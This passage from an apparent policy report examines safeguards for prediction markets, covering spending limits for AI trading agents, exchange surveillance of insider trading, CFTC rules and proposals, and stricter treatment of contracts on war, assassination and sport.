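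It is less clear how far the CFTC's own rules fill the gap. In 2024 a subcommittee of the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee recommended that the agency list its existing rules relevant to AI, look for gaps and confirm its oversight of "increasingly autonomous models". The subcommittee suggested that staff guidance or new rules might follow. Exchanges can also impose limits through their own rulebooks.

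Kalshi's requirement that customers pay in full provides some of the same protection as preset limits, but it does not stop a duplicate order, an order at an absurd price or a $5,000 bet on a single event if the account holds enough money.

### Two designs from 2026

Where the law allows it, companies decide which limits an agent's owner gets. Two products launched within five weeks of each other took very different approaches.

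Public announced its product with Kalshi on 23 September. A customer describes a strategy in ordinary language, and Public's chatbot turns it into a visual plan with fixed rules. She must approve the plan before it can run. According to Grigera Naón, the plan then runs as fixed code and cannot trade outside the conditions she chose. A rule might alert her, or buy or sell automatically, when the odds of a rate cut change.

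In this design, the AI helps write the strategy, and a program close to a fixed-rule bot then does the trading. The owner can read in advance what the program will do, and a false news story cannot change its rules. But she gives up the agent's ability to respond to events that nobody foresaw.

She also approves the plan only once, so if the chatbot misunderstands her and she misses it, the program will repeat the mistake every time the conditions arise. Even a correct rule can spend more than she intended. Suppose she approves "buy $50 of 'yes' whenever the price falls below 20 cents". If the price falls below that level 20 times in an afternoon, the program spends $1,000, unless the plan also limits the total.

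Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, launched Agent OS on 20 August. It lets an AI agent make its own decisions but limits the agent's access to the user's money. The user connects an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude Code to a separate sub-account, similar to the separate account at Robinhood, and chooses which kinds of trading to allow. Binance blocks withdrawals from the sub-account by default. Cadena 3's *Binance permite a agentes de IA operar* reports that the user can require approval of every order or let the agent trade alone. Cointelegraph's *Binance opens crypto trading to AI agents with user-set controls* (2026) reports that the user can revoke the agent's access at any time.

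Binance sets no cap on how much an agent may trade or lose, so the amount in the sub-account serves as the limit. This is simple and hard to get wrong, but it lets the agent lose everything in the sub-account on one bad idea. It also does little to limit the size of the agent's bets. Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* lists margin and futures trading among the functions an agent can use, and both allow positions larger than the deposit. If an agent with $5,000 takes a $50,000 position, a 10% fall wipes out the deposit. The owner can avoid this by allowing only ordinary purchases.

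Caps are feasible, because Binance already uses them elsewhere. MENA Startup Digest's *Binance Launches Agent OS for AI-Powered Crypto Trading* reports daily limits on transactions from an agent's wallet, including $50,000 for ordinary currency swaps and $20 for one type of automated payment. The rival exchange Bybit said in a May 2026 press release that owners could cap assets and borrowing in an agent's sub-account.

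Jeff Li, Binance's vice-president of product, acknowledged that the company cannot see an agent's reasoning, which takes place on the user's computer or in the AI company's app. Binance could still enforce limits on orders, positions and losses, because it doesn't need to know why the agent wants to trade. An exchange can therefore apply the same limits to all agents, however well they reason, and to fixed-rule bots.

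Agents account for little of Binance's business so far. The Block's *Binance Intelligence* cites the exchange's own research, which put automated trades at 3.14% of volume in the week ending 19 October 2026. It also found that more than half of the requests to one of Binance's AI products were to build and run a strategy rather than recommend a trade. Many users evidently want to delegate trading decisions, so default limits will matter more than optional ones that few people set.

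### One mandate on a bad day

In this example, the agent has $5,000, a limit of $250 per event and a stop at a $500 daily loss. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore fees and assume the agent can sell at the latest price while a market is open.

At 9:00 the agent expects a central bank to cut interest rates from 4%. It buys 500 contracts on a cut this month at 30 cents, for $150, and 400 on a cut of exactly a quarter point at 25 cents, for $100. It then tries to buy 500 contracts on the rate ending the month below 4%, also at 30 cents. The limit blocks this order because it counts the three contracts together, since all of them pay nothing if the bank leaves rates alone. A separate $250 limit on each contract would have allowed the order, which would have put $400 at risk on one decision, and would have let the agent risk up to $750 in total.

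Adding up the cost works here because the same outcome ruins every contract. It is too strict for positions that offset one another, such as a "yes" and a "no" bought together for 97 cents. A more exact limit calculates the loss for each possible outcome and applies to the worst one. If the agent holds q contracts bought at price p, and x is the payout in a given outcome ($1 or $0), its loss in that outcome is

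sum of q × (p − x) over all its contracts on the event.

The three rate contracts lose the most, $400, if there is no cut. The offsetting pair gains 3 cents in every outcome. The software should give credit for an offset only after both purchases have gone through, because an agent that has bought only one half of the pair has an ordinary bet.

The rest of the day goes badly:

| Time | Event | Loss so far | Value of open contracts |
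|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent buys $250 of rate contracts | $0 | $250 |
| 10:00 | The bank leaves rates alone | $250 | $0 |
| 11:00 | The agent buys 500 contracts on a company's sales at 50 cents and 625 on a court ruling at 40 cents | $250 | $500 |
| 13:00 | The sales contract falls to 30 cents and the court contract to 24 cents | $450 | $300 |
| 14:00 | The court rules the other way, and its contract drops to $0 | $600 | $150 |
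| 17:00 | The company misses its sales target | $750 | $0 |

The agent stayed within every position limit, but its loss still exceeded the $500 stop. At 13:00 the loss was $450. The ruling then took the court contract from 24 cents to zero in one step, so the loss had already reached $600 when the software reacted. The software could not sell at a price in between, because no one was willing to pay 20 or 10 cents for a contract that had just become worthless.

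The stop halted the agent and canceled its open orders at 14:00, which prevented new bets but left its existing contracts in place. If the owner had sold the sales contracts then, she would have recovered $150, assuming there were still buyers. She kept them and lost $750 in total. A soft warning at a $400 loss would have reached her by 13:00, when she could still have sold everything and limited her loss to $450.

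To make sure that the loss never passes $500, the software has to look at what the agent could still lose. Before each purchase it should check that

losses already taken + worst-case loss on open contracts and waiting orders + worst-case loss on the new order ≤ $500.

At 11:00 the agent had already lost $250, so this test would have let it spend $250 on either the sales contract or the court contract, but not both, limiting its loss for the day to $500. But the test also prevents an agent making ordinary, unhedged bets from ever having more than $500 of its $5,000 in the market at once, unless it has first made a profit. An owner who wants the agent to use more of the account has to treat her loss limit as the point at which the agent stops trading, and accept that she could lose more.

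She also has to decide what happens after the stop. At 14:05 she may feel sure that the agent can win the money back, and a limit she can raise with two taps protects her little more than a warning would. Professional firms deal with this by having someone other than the trader control the limits. An exchange could do something similar for retail customers by applying reductions to a limit immediately and increases only the next day.

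## The case for surveillance by the exchange

The limits an owner sets on an AI trading agent apply to one account, so they don't stop a trader who spreads her orders over several accounts. They also don't help when the owner herself is breaking the rules. Supporters of surveillance by the exchange would have the exchange do most of the monitoring, because it receives the orders from every account.

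Suppose five new accounts each buy $400 of the same election contract within ten minutes, together pushing the price from 30 to 40 cents. An owner or broker who saw only one of these orders would have no reason to object, but the exchange can see that all five came from the same phone. In KJZZ's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*, Shana Bautista, Polymarket's head of intelligence and investigations, told NPR about a similar pattern, in which a burst of new accounts share a device and trade in quick succession.

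The comparison works the same way whether a person, a fixed-rule bot or an AI agent sent the orders. The exchange is also well placed to notice when 10,000 agents built on the same model buy the same wrong contract.

In The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026), Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that traders who break the exchange's rules are "committing crime in broad daylight". His example is George Santos, a former congressman who traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Mansour says that about 100 users complained within minutes. Users could see strange trading in the public order book, but only Kalshi could look up whose account it was. This case was easy, though, because the contract was about Santos's own attendance, which made him the obvious suspect.

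Outsiders, not just the exchange, can find such patterns on Polymarket International because its trades are on a public blockchain. NDTV's *Inside "Orcas"* reports that the nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective used those records to identify more than 150 wallets that may have traded on inside information about the US military, including dozens that had not been publicly identified before. But identifying the wallets' owners usually requires records that a company or the authorities hold.

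### What the CFTC requires of exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket US are designated contract markets, the legal term for derivatives exchanges that the CFTC licenses. Core Principle 4 of the Commodity Exchange Act requires these exchanges to be able to prevent manipulation and price distortion, monitor trading in real time and reconstruct trades. Core Principle 12 requires them to make and enforce rules against abusive practices.

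On 12 March 2026, the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight issued Staff Advisory 26-08 on prediction markets. The CFTC's announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), stresses Core Principle 3, under which an exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reads the advisory as a request for exchanges to analyse how someone could manipulate a contract, examine the data that will settle it and consult the leagues about sports contracts. Particle.news' short news summary, *CFTC Lays Out Path for Regulating Prediction Markets With Advisory and ANPRM*, adds that staff restated Core Principles 4 and 12 and the duty of real-time monitoring.

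The advisory repeats existing duties, as Regulatory Oversight (2026) points out, and the Act gives each exchange reasonable discretion over how to meet them, so two exchanges can comply while using very different systems. Exchanges cannot wait for the government to find wrongdoing, because the CFTC has separately told them that they have an independent duty to monitor their own markets, according to Kalbag's timeline in *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. These duties do not apply to Polymarket International, which NPR calls "essentially unregulated".

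The CFTC has found a weakness in the checks on prediction market customers. In most futures markets, customers trade through a broker, who verifies their identity and watches for money laundering, as CFTC staff explained in a December 2025 request for comment. Many prediction market customers deal directly with the clearinghouse, which holds their deposits and pays the winners, so no broker checks them.

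On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed rules to deal with this. According to The Block, the CFTC wrote that growth in retail trading had made it more important to address "identified AML/CFT gaps in non-intermediated clearing structures". AML/CFT refers to measures against money laundering and terrorist financing. Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules* says that each direct customer would need a designated broker to handle onboarding and risk disclosures, while the clearinghouse would still hold the money. These brokers would also apply anti-money-laundering procedures, according to UA.News' *US regulator proposes protections for prediction market clients*, which cites CoinDesk. The public has 60 days to comment, and the rules would take effect six months after final adoption.

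Exchanges can run checks even where the rules have a gap. Kalshi said in February 2026 that it checks every user's identity and screens for money laundering before allowing a trade. But it created its first dedicated anti-money-laundering team only in October, under the former FBI agent and prosecutor Sean Fern, according to KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026).

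Bringing in a broker could also make surveillance harder. In *Trading On Integrity* (2026), the law firm Katten advises exchanges that serve customers directly to combine their records of onboarding, funding, trading and withdrawals. If someone opens an account on Monday, funds it on Tuesday, places one winning bet and empties the account on Friday, an analyst has to see all four steps to notice anything odd. If the broker keeps the customer file and the exchange keeps the trades, they must share data to see the pattern.

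### From sign-up to referral

Suppose an employee in the finance department of a delivery company learns on 5 April that first-quarter orders passed the number named in a Kalshi contract. The company will publish the figure on 28 April. She buys 20,000 "yes" contracts at 40 cents, for $8,000, and stands to gain $12,000.

Kalshi's best chance to stop an insider comes before she trades. In June 2026, Kalshi introduced a risk score for each new market, based on six factors that include whether the contract concerns company results and how few people decide the outcome. Customers who want to trade in high-risk markets must first give their employment details, and the exchange screens out people it presumes to be insiders. This can block an employee without an investigation if she names her employer honestly, but it probably won't stop her if she lies because, according to PureSource News, Kalshi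 verifies the answer only if an investigation calls for it.

Kalshi has better information about political campaigns. Its software compares customers' names with Federal Election Commission lists of salaried campaign staff, according to its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, in ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). In July the company said it had blocked "dozens" of staffers from trading on elections. At least one staffer told NPR that they had got around the block, and shared records of recent trades. Most other markets have no such list. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, told Reuters that in corporate cases the people with inside information are often easy to identify, but that equivalent data can be impossible to collect for some prediction markets.

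If the employee gets through, the exchange has her orders, trading history and deposits, and it can add outside records. Bautista says Polymarket's election system collects "gigabytes" of data on each user from sources that include social media, campaign-finance records, banking partners and cryptocurrency companies. Polymarket also works with Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency between wallets, and with the data-analysis company Palantir. Kalshi built its own surveillance software and in February added a system from Solidus Labs, which mainly serves crypto exchanges. In August it added Nasdaq's market-surveillance platform to these two systems, according to *Kalshi Adds Nasdaq Surveillance Tech for CFTC Oversight* (Mitchell, 2026).

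The software must then select which trades to flag, and rules borrowed from the stock market can miss the employee, as DeNault and Daniel Taylor, a Wharton accounting professor, explain in *Prediction Market Surveillance* (2026). Company insiders who buy shares too early risk losing money when unrelated news moves the price, so they tend to wait until just before the announcement. Stock-market systems therefore concentrate on trades shortly before a large price move. The contract on delivery orders, however, depends only on the number the employee already knows, so she has every reason to buy on 5 April, before anyone else finds out. A rule that checks only the last two days before the announcement would miss her trade by three weeks.

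DeNault and Taylor recommend a second review after the contract settles, when the exchange can see who made an unusually large profit. This should catch more insiders, but by then the exchange may have paid them. An alert before settlement lets the exchange freeze the account while it still holds both sides' stakes.

DeNault and Taylor also advise against alerts that depend on a fixed price change. A trader who buys 100 contracts at 5 cents and wins earns 1,900%, but only $95. One who buys 20,000 contracts at 80 cents and wins earns 25%, or $4,000. An alert based on percentages would flag the wrong trader, so they would measure each trader's gain in dollars. High win rates can mislead too, because a trader who buys only strong favourites will usually win.

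Bautista gets an alert on her phone when a Polymarket user triggers a certain number of red flags. Kalshi's surveillance team monitors software alerts and customer tips around the clock. An analyst reviewing the employee's trade would compare it with her earlier bets and look for a link to the company. DeNault says his team searches social media, employment records and other public information for such links. The analyst might also ask the employee to explain the trade. If she cites a published forecast as her reason, the analyst may close the case, though a guilty trader could give the same answer.

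Kalshi can freeze an account while it investigates. *Kalshi Ups Surveillance, Says It Referred ‘Several’ Cases To Law Enforcement* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that Mansour wrote that the exchange had run more than 200 investigations in the past year and "froze relevant accounts". More than a dozen of those investigations became active cases.

At the end of an investigation, someone must decide whether to close the case, discipline the trader under the exchange's rules or refer her to the authorities. Kalshi's rulebook is stricter than federal law because it forbids all trading on inside information, so the exchange can punish some trades that a prosecutor could not. In the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, five disciplinary actions and more than 20 referrals to law enforcement.

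The companies' accounts suggest the following division of work:

| Step | Mostly software | Mostly people |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Check identity, match names, block people on a list | Choose the lists and the markets they cover |
| Alert | Compare each trade with the thresholds | Set the thresholds |
| Triage | Count red flags and rank alerts | Decide which alerts to investigate |
| Case file | Collect trades, deposits and device records | Judge whether the trader had inside information |
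| Freeze | Stop trading and withdrawals | Decide whether the evidence justifies it |
| Outcome | Keep the record | Close the case, discipline the trader or refer her |

The division of work between software and analysts is least clear at triage. Asaf Meir, the chief executive of Solidus, calls his company's platform "agentic", which suggests that AI does some of the analysts' work. Kalshi's quarterly figures start with investigations, so they exclude any alerts that software closed before a person reviewed them.

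### How much time each alert gets

Polymarket's investigations team has 16 people, and Bautista says it receives "hundreds of alerts a day". If that means 300, and all 16 people spend 40 hours a week on nothing but alerts, the team has 640 hours a week. That averages about 91 hours a day over seven days, or about 18 minutes per alert.

That would be enough for a quick look, but an investigation takes much longer. If a first look takes five minutes, the team spends 25 hours a day on first looks and has 66 hours left for investigations. At ten hours per investigation, it can start six or seven a day, about 2% of the alerts. If 5% of the alerts needed investigating, that would take 150 hours a day, more than the team's total of 91.

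In general, a team can keep up only if

A × (t + s × h) ≤ H,

where A is the number of alerts a day, t the hours for a first look, s the share of alerts it investigates, h the hours per investigation and H the hours available. Suppose Polymarket lowers its thresholds and gets 600 alerts a day with the same staff. First looks now take 50 hours, and the remaining 41 allow only four investigations a day. The extra alerts have cut the number of cases the team can pursue by more than a third. More sensitive software can therefore catch fewer wrongdoers unless the exchange also hires more people or finds a faster way to dismiss innocent trades.

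Kalshi seems to rely on software even more heavily. Its two outside reviewers, Taylor and Lisa Pinheiro of the consultancy Analysis Group, examined nearly 900,000 alerts and more than 500 million trades, according to Analysis Group's *Kalshi Adopts Surveillance Recommendations from Independent Committee* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 550 trades. ABC News found about a dozen people in the monitoring room when it visited in May. If the alerts came in over a year, Kalshi received about 2,500 a day, and a team of 12 working 40 hours a week would have 100 seconds for each. If they came in over two years, the team would have 200 seconds.

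An analyst cannot investigate suspected insider trading in 100 seconds. One suspicious episode may set off many alerts, so the workload may be lighter than it looks, and the team may have grown since May. Even so, either software must be dismissing or grouping most of the alerts, or analysts must be closing them after a quick look. On the same one-year assumption, the 150 investigations in the first quarter would be about one for every 1,500 alerts. The real share was probably higher, because trading was lighter early in the year and presumably set off fewer alerts.

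Sources told Reuters in May of just over 400 suspicious trades, or about three a day over the roughly 135 days from January to mid-May. This count is harder to turn into a workload, because one investigation can cover several trades. A dozen people can handle three a day, so the difficult part is identifying those trades among the thousands of alerts.

Taylor and Pinheiro found that markets with about 98% of trading volume offered little opportunity for early access to inside information, and they recommended concentrating on the markets where people are most likely to have it. Kalshi agreed in November to adjust its thresholds accordingly. KJZZ reported in October that customers had bet more than $260 billion on Kalshi so far in 2026, so the remaining 2% is still about $5 billion. The 98% must also include many sports markets, where players and team staff can learn of an injury before the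 public does.

### Objections to relying on exchanges

Exchanges earn fees from trading, so closing a busy account costs them revenue. Mansour replies that tolerating insiders would cost more, because customers leave a market they think is unfair. The argument is plausible for insider trading, since insiders take money from the market makers an exchange needs. It is much weaker for wash trading, which costs other customers little directly and makes the exchange look busier. Exchanges may encourage wash trading. In its December proposal, the CFTC said that rewards for reaching aggressive volume targets could lead to manipulation.

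A report about Polymarket shows how growth and control can conflict. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Tupikova (2026) in iGaming Times, a payment processor was rejecting more than 80% of the company's US deposits as fraudulent in February. The Journal also reported that Polymarket had dropped an anti-money-laundering control while fraudsters ran $10 million through the platform, and that its compliance chief resigned after writing up the problem. The investigation concerns payment fraud rather than insider trading, but Polymarket decides how much to spend on preventing both.

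Some exchanges also have affiliates that trade on them. The law firm Davis Polk warns that such affiliates might get preferential treatment or access to inside information. A surveillance team also has a conflict of interest when it investigates a sister company. The CFTC has proposed rules on these relationships. It can also punish an exchange that fails to enforce its own rules, which gives the exchange a reason to act even when doing so is against its commercial interest. According to NPR, the agency has so far done little to police these markets and has left most of that work to the companies.

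Critics also object that exchanges keep their alert thresholds secret. Bautista declined to discuss Polymarket's thresholds, citing the security of the system. Her concern is reasonable, because a trader who knew that the system flagged bets above $5,000 could place two bets of $4,900 instead. But an exchange can keep its thresholds from traders and still show them to a regulator or an outside auditor. It could also publish how many alerts it received, how many a person read and how many led to action, none of which would help anyone evade detection.

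Kalshi has taken some steps toward this. Its outside committee studied the thresholds, and the company promised in February that the committee would publish statistics on flagged trades, investigations and disciplinary cases. But the committee is less independent than an outside auditor would be. Kalshi appointed it, and one of its two members, Taylor, is also working with Solidus on the surveillance system and wrote the article on surveillance with Kalshi's head of enforcement.

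The companies' claims of success are hard to check and sometimes don't match. ABC News reported in May that Kalshi said it had opened more investigations in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it opened more than 200. In June, Kalshi announced that the figure for that quarter was "150+". Both could be true if Kalshi counted investigations differently, but an outsider cannot tell whether its pace was about three times the 2025 average or more than four times.

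DeNault's statement that name matching has "prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading" also goes further than the evidence. Kalshi bars campaign staff from election markets whether or not they know anything useful, so a blocked staffer may not have had inside information. Bautista says that her team could "potentially" identify the people involved in every case it has worked, but those cases don't include insiders who never set off an alert.

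An auditor could test for missed cases by adding simulated insider trades to a copy of the exchange's records and counting how many the software flags. The auditor could also investigate a random sample of profitable accounts that set off no alert. The House Oversight Committee is investigating both companies' enforcement, and the companies briefed it behind closed doors in June, according to WHYY's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races*.

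Finally, effective surveillance depends on the exchange knowing who its customers are. Polymarket US requires real identities, but people can still trade anonymously on Polymarket International. Bautista replies that crypto trades are rarely completely anonymous, and her team combines information from both venues. Polymarket has referred nearly 100 wallets to the authorities, according to Assodigitale's *Polymarket segnala quasi 100 wallet sospetti alle autorità*, so investigation is still possible. But anonymity slows it, and a suspect can sell her contracts and move the money before the team identifies her.

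AI agents may make it harder for investigators to link accounts by the machine they trade from. An agent can run on a rented server instead of its owner's phone, so hundreds of unrelated customers may appear to share a machine, and one person with five agents on five servers may look like five people. The exchange can still compare the timing of the accounts' orders and the source of their deposits, but it will need identity checks more than before.

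Even an exchange that identifies every customer sees only the trading on its own market. An insider can buy half her contracts on Kalshi and half on Polymarket, and keep each purchase too small to raise an alert. Katten suggests that exchanges adopt common identifiers for contracts on the same event, so that analysts can compare trading across venues. The exchanges would also have to share customer records to discover that the same person bought on both.

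## The case for stricter treatment of the riskiest markets

Pre-trade approval, preset limits and surveillance all examine orders or accounts. Supporters of stricter treatment for the riskiest markets would start with the contract.

Suppose a contract asks whether the United States will strike a named country by Friday. An officer who knows the plan can send an order that passes every check described so far, because it is small, fits her agent's mandate, and has her own approval. Surveillance may catch her afterwards, and the exchange may withhold her winnings. But punishing her would not make the plan secret again if her buying had already raised the price and alerted the target country's government.

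Supporters of this view therefore want riskier contracts to face closer scrutiny. An exchange could apply its ordinary rules to a market on inflation, set stricter requirements for traders in a market on one company's sales, and refuse to list the strike contract.

### What makes a market risky

The number of people who decide the outcome matters most. Millions of voters decide a national election, so nobody can be sure of the result in advance or fix it alone, while a baseball pitcher decides by himself whether to throw a bad pitch. Government decisions fall in between, because even when one official has the final say, advisers prepare the decision and others carry it out. All of them may know the outcome before the public does.

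The harm is greater when the people involved hold official secrets. In its proposed rule on event contracts, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC warns that contracts on intelligence activities could give foreign spies a reason to target people with security clearances. The victims would then include people who have never traded.

A market can also affect the event it is about. Someone who holds "yes" contracts on an attack has a reason to help it happen. The CFTC adds that people planning an attack could buy "no" to make it look unlikely and draw attention away from the target. This deception works only if the authorities take the price seriously, so the danger grows as the market gains a reputation for accuracy.

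Thin trading makes a price cheaper to distort. The median market on Polymarket attracted $5,817 in total, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). But thin trading also limits what an insider can win, because she needs other people to bet against her.

When a contract's wording is ambiguous, whoever settles it has power over who gets paid. For example, a contract on a military strike may not make clear whether a country shooting down a drone just outside its border counts. Reports from a war may also conflict for days, and an exchange employee who knows how the exchange will rule has inside information.

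Narrow questions make inside knowledge more valuable. The Collective compared 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. A "yes" contract cost 10 cents on average if it named a single day, 25 cents if it covered up to a week, and 43 cents if it covered a longer period. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet makes a profit of about $9,000, $3,000 or $1,325, so someone who knows the date of an attack can make almost seven times as much from a one-day contract as from one covering more than a week.

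### Longshot bets on military action

The Collective looked for signs of inside information in all 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It concentrated on longshot bets, which it defines as purchases by one wallet of at least $2,500 of an outcome within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less.

The study found 66,425 such bets, of which 14% picked the winning outcome. In political markets the figure was 25%. The Collective then divided the political markets by who decides the outcome:

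| Who decides | Examples | Longshot bets | Share that won | Collective's rating of insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group or institution | Military action, central bank decisions, court rulings | 8,658 | 27.6% | High |
| One politician | Words in a speech, attendance at an event | 422 | 14.7% | Medium |
| The public | Elections, approval ratings | 11,438 | 23.5% | Low |

In military and defence markets, which belong to the group category, 51.8% of longshot bets won, far more than in other markets. If prices had been accurate, no more than about 35% should have won, and fewer still if many of the bets cost 10 or 20 cents.

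The Collective acknowledges that a high win rate does not prove insider trading, since luck or a mispriced market can also produce one. Luck is more plausible than it first appears because the study counts bets rather than events, and one event can decide many bets. For example, one US strike on Iran in June 2025 decided 19 longshot bets in three markets.

Suppose five possible strikes each have a 20% chance, the market prices them correctly, and one strike does not make another more likely. Two or more will happen about 26% of the time. Suppose two do, and rising tension beforehand had drawn 30 longshot bets to each of them but only 10 to each of the other three. Then 60 of the 90 bets win, a win rate of 67%, even though no one had inside information.

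Some winners may simply have reacted quickly to the news. A trader who sees the first reports of explosions and buys at 30 cents, before others notice, has made a successful longshot bet. The Collective removed trades made after the strike from its Iran case study, but it does not describe doing the same for the 52% figure.

The timing of the bets is also weaker evidence than it looks. In most of the 12 hours before military markets closed, winning longshots outnumbered losing ones. But the Collective counts back from the moment Polymarket settled the market, and an attack can settle a market weeks before its deadline. Every "yes" bet made just before such an early close wins by definition, even if the bettor was guessing.

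Other winners may have copied an insider. According to the Collective, some AI bots look for signs of insider trading and alert people so they can bet on the same side. An agent with this strategy could profit from a military secret that neither it nor its owner had seen. An owner who reviewed the order would learn only that the agent had detected unusual buying.

The Collective looked for patterns that general mispricing would not explain. It found that 18% of wallets making longshot bets in markets decided by a group won at least 90% of them, compared with 11% in markets decided by the public. This points towards inside information, though these percentages also include any wallet that made only one longshot bet and won it by luck.

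The results are a good reason to watch military markets more closely, but they give much less support to the Collective's suggestion of restricting group-decided markets in general. Military bets raise the average win rate for that category to 27.6%, so the court, central bank and other markets in it must have had a lower win rate, perhaps no higher than that of election markets.

### Knowing an outcome and controlling it

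In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026), Macey and Enriques, law professors at Yale and Bocconi, argue that regulators should worry more about traders who can change the outcome than about traders who know it.

They would let people trade on better information unless obtaining or using it breached a duty. A meteorologist with a better forecast could bet on a hurricane. A Google engineer could not use confidential company data to bet on Google, because the data belongs to his employer. They think the law should protect the employer and does not need to make both sides of a bet equally well informed.

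Macey and Enriques distinguish three kinds of manipulation. A trader can try to move the price by buying, but this usually costs her money. If she pays 60 cents for contracts worth 40, she loses 20 cents on each one on average, and better-informed traders will sell to her. A trader can also spread lies, which is ordinary fraud. The third kind, changing the event itself, is the most serious in prediction markets.

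They call a contract "corruption-prone" if its payout depends on something that a trader can materially influence, directly or through people under her influence. A contract can meet this definition even if nobody has tried to cheat. They model their approach on life insurance law, which lets people insure the life of a spouse, whose death would be a real loss to them. The law refuses to recognise a policy on a stranger, even if the holder has done no harm, because the holder would profit from the stranger's death.

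By the same reasoning, an exchange should not list a contract on whether a pitcher's first pitch will be a ball or how many yellow cards a referee will show. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. Such rigging would be hard to detect by monitoring the game, because pitchers often throw balls. Macey and Enriques also object to contracts on flight delays and power cuts, which crew, engineers or even outsiders could cause.

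A little arithmetic shows why limits on the size of bets cannot solve this problem. Suppose someone holds q "yes" contracts on an event with probability π, and can make it certain at a personal cost of C. Acting raises the expected value of her contracts by (1 − π) × q, so she has a financial reason to act when

(1 − π) × q > C.

If a chief executive holds 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if she says an unlikely word during an earnings call, and there is a 10% chance that she would have said it anyway, saying it is worth $900 to her. She loses almost nothing by saying one word, so even ten contracts would be a temptation. This worry is realistic, since the head of a large cryptocurrency exchange once read out the whole list of words that people had bet he would use on a call.

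That example does little harm outside the market, and Macey and Enriques would consider leaving harmless contracts like it to the exchanges. They treat George Santos's bet on his own attendance at the State of the Union address similarly. But the CFTC found that Santos had also tried to move the price in his favour by posting misleading statements about his plans, so the people who traded against him did lose money.

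Macey and Enriques disagree with the Collective about contracts on one person's behaviour. The Collective rates these contracts as medium risk because few people know what the person will do, while Macey and Enriques consider them among the clearest cases for a ban because that person can decide the outcome. A sensible policy would assess knowledge and control separately, since an employer check might keep out people who know a company's sales figures but would not remove a referee's power over a match.

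Their exception for central bank decisions is harder to defend. They would allow these contracts, even though a small committee controls the outcome, because businesses need to hedge against interest rate changes. Yet they also say that businesses hardly use prediction markets to hedge. A better reason to allow them is that outsiders can forecast interest rates from public data, so the price can be informative without help from insiders.

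### The CFTC's proposal on war, assassination and sport

A provision of US law known as the Special Rule already allows the CFTC to ban event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law firm Cahill (2026) explains that the CFTC's 2011 regulation banned all five categories without defining them or specifically requiring a public-interest finding, which led to repeated disputes.

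On 10 June 2026 the CFTC proposed a replacement that would define gaming, explain when a contract "involves" one of the listed activities, and set out what the CFTC should weigh before banning a contract. Sheppard Mullin's *CFTC Proposes Framework for Prediction Markets* points out that the proposal was approved by the agency's only commissioner at the time.

Whether a contract "involves" an activity depends on what can make the contract pay out. The National Law Review (2026) gives the example of a contract on whether a foreign leader will be out of office by a certain date. The contract never mentions assassination, but it would pay out if the leader were assassinated, so the CFTC would treat it as involving assassination. The exchange could avoid this by limiting the contract to other causes, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

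The CFTC would then ask whether the price provides useful information, whether the contract is especially open to manipulation or leaks, whether its settlement terms are clear, and whether the exchange can police it. No single factor would decide the matter. An exchange could improve its case by checking identities and barring likely insiders.

The CFTC calls contracts on war, terrorism and assassination "highly likely to be against the public interest". Much of its reasoning concerns information. Soldiers who know where an attack will happen cannot lawfully trade on that knowledge, and most other people have little basis for a forecast. The price is therefore a poor guide to the probability of an attack when soldiers obey the law, but an illegal trade by one of them may move the price and reveal the plan.

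This is the strongest argument for refusing to list such contracts, though it understates how much outsiders can know. Analysts can follow ship movements and public statements, and even a rough estimate of the chance of war might help a shipping company choose a route. The argument is stronger for a contract on the exact day or place of an attack than for one on whether two countries will be at war next year.

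The CFTC treats sport more leniently. It considers contracts on final scores, tournament winners and season-long statistics unlikely to be contrary to the public interest, provided the exchange has suitable safeguards. Many players affect these results, and an attempt to rig one may show up in a player's performance. The CFTC takes the opposite view of contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, single actions by a named player and school sport. Contracts on pure chance, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, would probably also fail the public-interest test, because no trader can know anything about the outcome in advance.

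Contracts on elections, awards and economic indicators would generally fall outside the Special Rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026). A contract on a chief executive's choice of words would very likely fall outside it too, because it involves neither a game nor a crime. The only obstacle to listing it would be the exchange's general duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. The proposal therefore follows Macey and Enriques closely on sport but leaves a gap for contracts on business and politics.

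Macey and Enriques partly disagree with this case. They would stop treating the risk of inside information as a reason for a ban, unless a leak would do exceptional harm or the people who know the outcome can also influence it. A market on a military strike would meet both conditions.

The public had until 27 July to comment, and the rule was still a proposal when Macey and Enriques wrote in August. It covers only exchanges registered with the CFTC, so it would not close the markets on Polymarket's international venue that produced the 52% figure.

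Congress could go further. Macey and Enriques count at least eight bills on insider trading in prediction markets. Two, both called the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act, would restrict federal officials and staff rather than contracts. The Collective describes a third, the BETS OFF Act, which would ban betting on war, terrorism, assassination, government actions and any event whose outcome one individual could know or control. Read literally, the ban would cover contracts on central bank decisions and many on company results, which most supporters of a risk-based approach would keep.

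### The case for letting insiders trade

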